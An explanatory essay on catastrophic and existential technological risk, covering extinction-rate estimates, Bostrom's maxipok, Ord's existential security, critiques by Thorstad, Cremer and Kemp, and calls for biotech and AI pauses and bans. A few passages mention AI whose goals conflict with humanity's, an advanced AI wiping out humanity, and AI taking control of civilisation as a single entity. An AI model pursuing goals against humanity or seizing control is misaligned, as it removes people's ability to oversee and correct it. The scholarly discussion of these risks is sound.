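# What advocates of reducing catastrophic technological risk aim for, and whether growing power expands both harm and mitigation

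## What is a catastrophic technological risk?

A catastrophic technological risk is a chance of worldwide harm from something people have made or learned to do. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case. Specialists now estimate greater risk from engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many scholars also consider technologies that nobody has invented yet. A small academic field, often called existential risk studies, examines these risks, and a wider circle of people around it wants governments and companies to act.

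Efforts to reduce catastrophic technological risk raise two questions. The first is what advocates aim for, since outsiders often suppose they want to eliminate every hazard they can see. The second is how growing technological power affects the balance between harm and protection, since the knowledge that helps one person build a new pathogen may help another build a vaccine. Both questions need some definitions first, because people don't clearly distinguish "hazard", "risk" and "catastrophe" in ordinary speech.

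### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely the harm is. The *Definition* from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) similarly describes a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) presents the current UN catalogue of hazards, which has 281 entries. UNDRR excludes armed conflict from its definition because humanitarian law and national legislation deal with it. People who study catastrophic risk include armed conflict because nuclear war is one of their central cases.

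PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on a UN website about disasters, defines risk as hazard multiplied by exposure (who and what is in the way) and by vulnerability (how badly they would suffer). PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* adds a period of time, so that disaster risk is the likelihood of loss within, say, a year or a century. Risk can therefore change a lot while the hazard stays the same. For example, the risk from a flask of smallpox virus in a locked freezer rises if the lock breaks or if fewer people are immune, and it falls if a country stocks up on vaccine.

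*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, uses "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The book sets no exact threshold, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not qualify, while an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million would, even if some region escaped unharmed.

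Humanity could recover from many such disasters, but an existential risk threatens one from which it could not. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines this as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as "endurable", meaning only that it would end, not that anyone should accept it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis warns that writers often use "existential risk" for the catastrophe itself, and often when they mean only extinction.

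Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition can't simply be extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Some outcomes that leave people alive also seem about as bad. A war or pandemic might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

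The wider definition has its own problems. If it counts the value actually lost, nobody living under a world dictatorship could be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might yet fall. Greaves still thinks such a definition reasonable, but she tentatively favours definitions based on expected loss for a different reason. If actual loss is what counts, helping somebody across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The wider definition also depends on a value judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, and the word "potential" is unclear until someone says potential for what. Ord's answer bears directly on what advocates want, because he argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, an irrevocable decision to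 give up further technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe.

A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe without causing human extinction. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report one modelling study in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, and another group's work that predicts less soot and milder effects. Even the milder effects would surely count as a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors poorly equipped to deal with the next threat.

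### Natural and human-made risk

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease threatened people long before they had much technology. Nobody can directly measure the total risk of extinction from such sources, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, and a list of known dangers might miss some. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on this risk.

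If the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, at a rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A long record of survival is therefore evidence against high rates. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be only one in ten. This is what Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mean when they call the annual risk "likely" to be below 1 in 870,000. The same test gives 1 in 87,000 if one counts only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. A far more cautious test over those 200,000 years, which rules out only rates that would have made survival a one-in-a-million event, gives 1 in 14,000. All these figures are upper bounds, so the true rate could be much lower.

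One objection is that only survivors can make this calculation, so humanity's long record of survival may be a run of luck that any observer would find in their past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that a species must develop science before it can make the calculation. In their simplest model, science arises by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for the bias raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slowly science arises. If extinction were that frequent, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short record. The objection succeeds only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop and can hardly ever arise sooner, which the researchers find implausible.

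Other evidence is consistent with them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike Earth about once every 6 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but the largest of the past 2 million years, at Toba 74,000 years ago, does not seem to have brought humanity close to extinction.

The ceiling holds only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it does not cover nuclear weapons, which have existed for about eighty years, or engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the nuclear risk with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of his odds would give an extinction risk for that year of about 1 in 3,000,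 more than four times the most cautious natural ceiling. This is thin evidence, because the one in a thousand is an assumption and 1962 was hardly a typical year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that this part of their case relies far more on speculation.

Natural and human-made risks also overlap more than the figures show. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum, who cautions that the 1 in 870,000 figure ignores how an old threat might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. A natural disease spreads faster by aeroplane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. But this objection does little to support the idea that nature is the main danger. For a natural disease to pose an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would have to multiply the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times using the 1 in 870,000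 figure, so nearly all of the danger would come from those human-made conditions.

Estimates of total existential risk are much higher. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent for the century. That is about a thousand times the ceiling on natural risk, which is 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. The ceiling is based on fossils and a simple model, whereas the higher estimates are subjective, as Bostrom acknowledged. They also come from people who chose to study the subject, many of them presumably because they already thought the danger serious.

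Later estimates still rest on judgement rather than measurement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's literature review of March 2025 gave two overall figures. One was Ord's 2020 estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and the other was a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100, from a 2008 survey of specialists. Ord offers his figure only as the right order of magnitude. Most of it comes from the one in ten chance he assigns to AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and he puts engineered pandemics at one in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's figures for pandemics and climate change are too high. In a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, which covered only AI, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording of the question. This measures how widespread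 the worry is among people who build the technology, but not whether they are right.

The claim that most of the risk is human-made is better supported than any single estimate of the risk. It requires only that natural risk is low, for which the evidence is good, and that human-made risk is more than about one in several thousand per century. Someone who thinks Ord's estimates are ten times too high can still accept it.

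### How small risks add up

Even a small annual risk adds up over time. If the risk stays constant at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each year, about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. This rate is almost exactly the low end of the range that Bostrom reported, 10 per cent a century.

| Constant risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
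|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 14,000 a year | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| One in six a century | 83% | 16% | under 0.01% |

Specialists call the annual figure the hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent would raise the chance of surviving a thousand years from 37 to about 61 per cent. But any constant rate above zero eventually leads to catastrophe, so Ord looks past surviving this century to what he calls existential security, a condition in which the risk is low and stays low. The table also assumes that the rate never changes. There is little reason to expect that while people keep inventing things, because new technology could raise or lower the rate.

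### Who the advocates are

People could hardly worry about human extinction until they believed that species die out, which most naturalists doubted before Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons around 1800. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the early interest to writers such as Mary Shelley, whose novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that kills almost everyone. The atomic bomb led scientists to take up the subject seriously after 1945. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year. In 1947 the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock, on which the time left until midnight represents how close the world is to global destruction. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a 1955 manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human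 race. The manifesto led in 1957 to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the nuclear danger.

A distinct field formed only in the early 2000s. Beard and Torres describe its first participants as transhumanists, people who hope that technology will carry humanity beyond its biological limits. Critics have complained that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future still reflects transhumanism and that most people would not share it. After 2009 the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources, brought in money, recruits and longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to future generations. More recently, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have turned attention to how global systems fail, and they tend to care less about the ethics.

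The advocates include philosophers such as Ord, natural scientists, and university centres such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped to produce the extinction ceiling and has since closed. Private money has mattered a good deal. The *Author Correction* (2019) by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues lists the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project and the European Research Council as funders. Some advocates build AI themselves. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though many other research leaders consider extinction from AI highly unlikely. Scholars have moved freely between these groups without greatly changing their views, as Beard and Torres observe, but the groups do not share one set of values, so claims about what "the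 advocates" want are safest when they name specific advocates.

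## Do advocates want to remove every hazard they can see?

The best-known advocates don't want to remove every hazard they can see. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) says people shouldn't stop technological progress even though it carries existential risk. He thinks it makes sense to stop or delay some technologies, such as biological weapons, but finds it hard to say which technology policy would be best overall. He wants to lower the total chance of existential catastrophe, and removing a hazard doesn't always do that.

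Advocates don't agree that people should simply remove the danger from asteroids, even though it is among the most visible hazards. Ord thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, as Thorstad notes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, and they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

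Bostrom thinks mapping large asteroids would help only a little, because asteroids pose a small risk over a century. He suggests that a refuge might do more for the money. A small group would live in quarantine, perhaps deep underground, with supplies for a decade or more and tools for subsistence farming. The refuge would not prevent a plague, a nuclear winter or an unforeseen disaster, but the group could start again afterwards.

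### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom sums up his aim in a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argues for it from the number of people who might live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live on it. Reducing the chance of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The FAQ puts the gain at ten billion lives or more, which is a hundred times what follows from its own numbers. Bostrom concludes that existential risk should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of concern for humankind as a whole.

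Bostrom doesn't treat his maxipok rule as absolute. He acknowledges moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe, and he offers the rule as an aid to setting priorities. He also says the argument for it depends on moral assumptions that many but not all people accept.

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which some people favour as a form of precaution. Bostrom rejects maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. Since extinction is possible whatever people do, following maximin would mean choosing the action that would be best if extinction were about to happen. People would then have no reason to prepare for the future and should enjoy the time they had left.

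Maxipok avoids this result because it compares probabilities. Suppose one policy leaves a 10 per cent chance of extinction and another leaves a 5 per cent chance. Maximin ranks them equally because extinction is the worst outcome of both, but maxipok favours the safer one.

### Why giving up technology would count as failure

Bostrom has several practical reasons for not wanting to stop technological progress. Some technologies reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. Trying to halt all progress would probably fail and could easily increase the danger by causing conflict or by leading only some countries to give up a technology. There are also ways to reduce existential risk that require less sacrifice, and people sometimes have good reasons to do things that don't minimise it.

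His other reason is more controversial. He thinks humanity's never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. This follows from his 2013 paper, where he sorts such catastrophes into four classes using the idea of "technological maturity", roughly the highest level of economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
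| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | People survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is irredeemably bad |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them |

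If people removed all technological hazards by giving up new technology forever, they would, by Bostrom's definition, bring about permanent stagnation, one of the outcomes he most wants to avoid, even if they were safe and content. Ord takes a similar view of any irrevocable decision to give up further progress. But Bostrom's definition covers only permanent failure, so it doesn't rule out delaying a dangerous technology for years or even decades.

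Bostrom has also proposed differential technological development as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, describes it as speeding up technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it.

For the same reason, Bostrom would rather aim for a sustainable trajectory than for the sustainable state people often imagine, in which a way of living could continue unchanged for a very long time. A sustainable trajectory is a course of development that humanity can safely follow over the long run, even if it couldn't safely stop at every point along the way. Somebody halfway across a busy road can't stay there, but they may still be on a good route to the other side. Similarly, a world with thousands of nuclear warheads and no reliable way to prevent their use might be tolerable as a stage, though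 it would be terrible to remain there.

### Low risk that stays low

Ord's existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, is one account of what advocates aim for. He says it doesn't require zero risk, which he considers an impossible target, and warns that trying to reach zero might well do harm.

Ord gives an example of why it matters that risk "stays low". If humanity reduced existential risk to 1 per cent a century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. Ord calls this an excellent start, but 100 centuries is only about 5 per cent of the time that *Homo sapiens* has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent and then 0.81 per cent, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

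The two cases differ in cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over all future time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a century adds up without limit, whereas the shrinking risks add up to 10 per cent. A constant risk could also be acceptable if it were small enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 per cent.

Ord compares the cumulative risk to a budget that all generations have to share. He thinks staying within it may be easier than it sounds, though it might seem to demand more and more effort from each generation. An institution that manages risks well can keep doing so for a long time, and research that helps people understand today's dangers may also help their descendants. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent, so that new ones eventually stop appearing.

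He therefore wants people to do two kinds of work at the same time. Some should deal with immediate dangers, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, while others make the changes that would stop fire from ever again being a serious threat. Removing the hazards people can see today is mostly the first kind of work.

### What one safer century is worth

Bostrom multiplies a small change in risk by the value of the whole future, as though surviving this century guaranteed that humanity would survive all later ones. Thorstad asks what happens if the danger continues. He uses a simple model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. The model also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

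The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. To find the expected value of the future, Thorstad multiplies the value of each century by the chance of surviving it and adds up the results:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

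Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, which is just fv. The original level of risk cancels out, as the example of halving this century's risk shows:

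| | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of surviving this century | 10 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Value of surviving it | 5v | 1,000v |
| Gain from halving the risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |

In this model, removing all of this century's risk, including hazards nobody had noticed, would have an expected benefit of only v, the value of one century, because the old level of risk would return afterwards. Cutting the risk by one trillionth would gain a trillionth of that value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

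Thorstad then makes the model more generous by letting later centuries be worth more than this one, since they might have more people leading better lives. If their value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 4.5v. That is still small beside Bostrom's 10^16 lives. He also considers lowering the risk from 20 to 2 per cent in this century and every later one. That would gain 45v, but humanity could still expect only about 49 more centuries.

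### Will the danger pass?

The gain becomes enormous only if the risk later falls very low. The idea that it will fall this far is called the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and suddenly acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some would limit what they did and survive, while others would perish.

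Thorstad calculates the value, under this hypothesis, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. That value depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards. The table shows it in centuries of human life.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
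| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The same action can therefore be worth 160 centuries or a tenth of one. It is worth most when the dangerous period is short and the world becomes extremely safe afterwards. Advocates who think that the present risk is around 20 per cent and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important have to believe that something like existential security is achievable. They therefore have a strong reason to care more about lasting institutions than about any particular hazard.

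Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Pessimists believe existential risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. To expect it to fall, pessimists need to explain why people will become much better at managing risk.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen, or why it would reduce the risk so much. He takes greater unity between countries as an example. A national government that cares only about its own people ignores most of the harm that an existential catastrophe would do. But China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so a union of all countries would multiply the number of people their governments cared about by less than seven. Even for a country with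 5 per cent, the number would grow only twentyfold. Thorstad thinks the pessimists need a much larger change.

Ord has a higher opinion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer. But the argument assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which they often don't, and that consumption rather than technology drives the risk. Settling other planets wouldn't solve the problem either. It would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks, natural and human-made.

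These objections show that advocates haven't made a detailed case for the time of perils, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might make civilisation safer by putting it under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. And advocates don't have to be sure that the danger will pass. Someone who gave the most favourable case in the table only a one in ten chance would still value the action at about 16 centuries. The argument for making existential risk a priority can therefore hold for someone with considerable doubts about the hypothesis, but not for someone nearly certain that it is false.

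### Hazards that nobody has seen

Removing visible hazards would also miss the ones that people don't know about or have badly misjudged. Bostrom thinks it quite possible that some of the biggest existential risks are still undiscovered. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, to illustrate the problem.

The United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers thought only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The extra 9 megatons were equal to about 600 Hiroshima bombs. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

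In 1946, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it couldn't. Nielsen is glad that they made their mistake about the lithium rather than about this much larger question.

Castle Bravo is an imperfect example of a hidden hazard, because everyone involved knew that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous but misjudged how dangerous it was. Nielsen's examples of leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, fit better. Their inventors intended to help people, and the harm became clear only after the products were in wide use. Neither product threatened civilisation, as Nielsen acknowledges. They show that people can overlook serious hazards for a long time, but not that an undiscovered hazard could kill everyone.

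Nielsen concludes that societies need to keep increasing what he calls the supply of safety. He compares the problem to fire. People rely on fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than trying to design matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Their surroundings have become much safer even though matches are still hazardous. By 2014, people in the United States were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

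Nielsen applies the same idea to "alignment", AI researchers' term for getting AI systems to do what people intend. He sees the deeper problem as how a civilisation can protect itself from new threats while preserving humane values, and thinks people will have to solve it "over and over again". Even if an advanced AI wiped out humanity, its successors would have to worry about whatever they built next.

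This is in tension with the time of perils, because if every generation has to deal with new and more powerful technologies, the danger may never end. Ord's version of security allows for this, since he expects the work to continue and asks only that the risk keep falling. But that depends on each generation inheriting much of the protection it needs. If new technologies keep making the old protection useless, Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is more realistic.

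### Whose aim is it?

Many people would find it strange to call a peaceful world a catastrophe because it had stopped inventing things. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, fairly shared life on Earth without major technological progress. They think most people would not see these as morally equivalent.

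Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook a "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold even one of these views, and that a small group should not decide which risks everyone else has to take.

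The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be fewer. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 replies, 90 per cent of them from men. Neither survey measured what ordinary people around the world wanted from the distant future. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular view may still be correct.

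The objection weakens Bostrom's idea of permanent stagnation more than it weakens the aim of preventing extinction, since Cremer and Kemp agree that most people would want to avoid extinction. Someone who doesn't care about technological maturity can also accept most of Bostrom's reasons for not stopping all technological progress, such as that vaccines protect people from pandemics and that an attempted worldwide halt might fail and cause conflict.

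Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first reach existential security and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what they want the future to be. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is secure without some idea of what that potential is. They accept that some cases are easy, such as nuclear winter, which almost nobody would want to live through. Cases are harder when making the world safer means giving up something many people value.

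Cremer and Kemp, who also study these risks, worry that advocates remove too few hazards. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century, but Cremer and Kemp say his policy recommendations favour research into making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. They see this as a risky choice that reflects his hopes for technology.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a different worry, drawing on the theory of "securitisation", which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. If leaders claim to be protecting humanity as a whole, somebody has to decide what its interests are and which measures will protect them. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states and experts would make those decisions and pass off their own interests as everybody's. They also think that talking about "risk"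 makes the problem worse, because an immediate threat may pass but some possibility of future harm always remains, so emergency powers could spread and never end.

Their main target is Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, rather than Ord. In 2020 Sears used "existential security" for a kind of security policy that puts humanity's survival first. Ord uses the term for a level of risk, which doesn't imply any emergency powers. The worry still applies to him to some extent, because somebody would have to keep the risk low, probably by watching for dangerous activity.

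Nielsen accepts much of this. He observes that surveillance has been important in preventing fires, plane crashes and nuclear war, and that it gives the people who watch power over the people they watch. He hopes better technical design can protect both safety and freedom, but says nobody yet knows how to do it. Advocates also have reason to be careful, because they count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. But a milder loss of freedom might not meet their definition, in which case it would carry no weight under maxipok.

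### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok but accepts its focus on the very long term. It presents a hypothetical future in which small terrorist groups can build biological weapons capable of killing everyone. In this scenario, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent for all time.

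If the future without the world government is worth 100 when people survive, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything reduces its expected value to 99. With the world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. The government is the better choice under Maxipok, which is based only on the chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though its expected value is lower. Forethought separates the government's "existential impact", a gain of 1 from certain survival, from its "trajectory impact", a loss of 5 in how good the future is if people survive.

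The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the risk of extinction were 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the world government would be slightly better, by 95 to 94. But the example shows that someone can care enormously about the distant future and still reject the safest option.

Maxipok would work well if almost all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless, because then the only thing worth changing would be the chance of getting a very good one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption Dichotomy and says that much of the case for the rule depends on it. Bostrom has similarly said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if there are many roughly equally plausible futures of varying quality.

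One argument for Dichotomy is that people in any reasonably good civilisation would gradually discover what was right and act on it, until their civilisation was close to the best possible. Small differences at the start therefore wouldn't matter in the end. Forethought finds this unconvincing. A dictator with permanent control of the world might learn what was right and not care, or might avoid learning it. Even people with good intentions might hold mistaken moral beliefs and devote vast resources to them.

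Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good any future can be. If a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace would come close to that limit, most futures in which humanity survives and does well would have nearly the same value. Forethought takes this argument seriously but doesn't think it is enough to justify Dichotomy, partly because nobody can be confident that the underlying moral theory is correct.

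Defenders of maxipok can also say that most things people do now will make no difference in a million years, whereas extinction certainly will. Forethought replies that some decisions made this century could become permanent, such as who controls advanced AI, what legal rights digital minds have, and who owns resources in space. This could happen, but no known political arrangement has lasted even ten thousand years, so the argument depends heavily on future technology making permanence possible.

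Forethought still considers reducing existential risk important, and would add work on the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent. Its suggestions include delaying the development of AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning countries and companies from claiming territory in space. Only the first of these would delay something that advocates usually list as a hazard.

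## What do they ask for in public: bans, pauses, a slower pace or better defences?

Bostrom's maxipok rule doesn't specify what a legislature should prohibit, and people who worry about the same danger often ask for very different things. Their public demands differ in the hazard they name, the action they want, the condition on which they would lift it, and what they would leave alone.

### Three demands from outside AI

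In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that such bacteria might carry antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses out of the laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them.

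Seven months later about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. Most experiments could go ahead with safeguards that matched the estimated danger, and for riskier work researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and little money yet depended on it.

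Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked for much more in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He feared genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves and a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, and he set no condition for starting again.

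Joy insisted that he was no Luddite, but people also expected new medicines from the fields he had named. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad prohibition. He argued that the work would go underground and that responsible scientists would lose the means to build defences. But he accepted narrower prohibitions, such as one on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

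The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 chose a narrow target of this kind. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that it might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either.

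Nobody could build such an organism yet, and they thought doing so would take at least a decade. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may work as longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of them had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

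Adamala and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead, which the Asilomar scientists mostly didn't do. The difference makes sense because biologists in 1975 could start with harmless genes in weakened bacteria and learn as they went, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain.

### Bans on superintelligence

Many people who now disagree about AI signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build some of the most capable systems, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People who favoured opposite policies could sign the statement because it named a hazard but proposed no action.

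Two months before, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to an American bill, quotes it. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly.

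Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to remain until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The hazards they list range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction.

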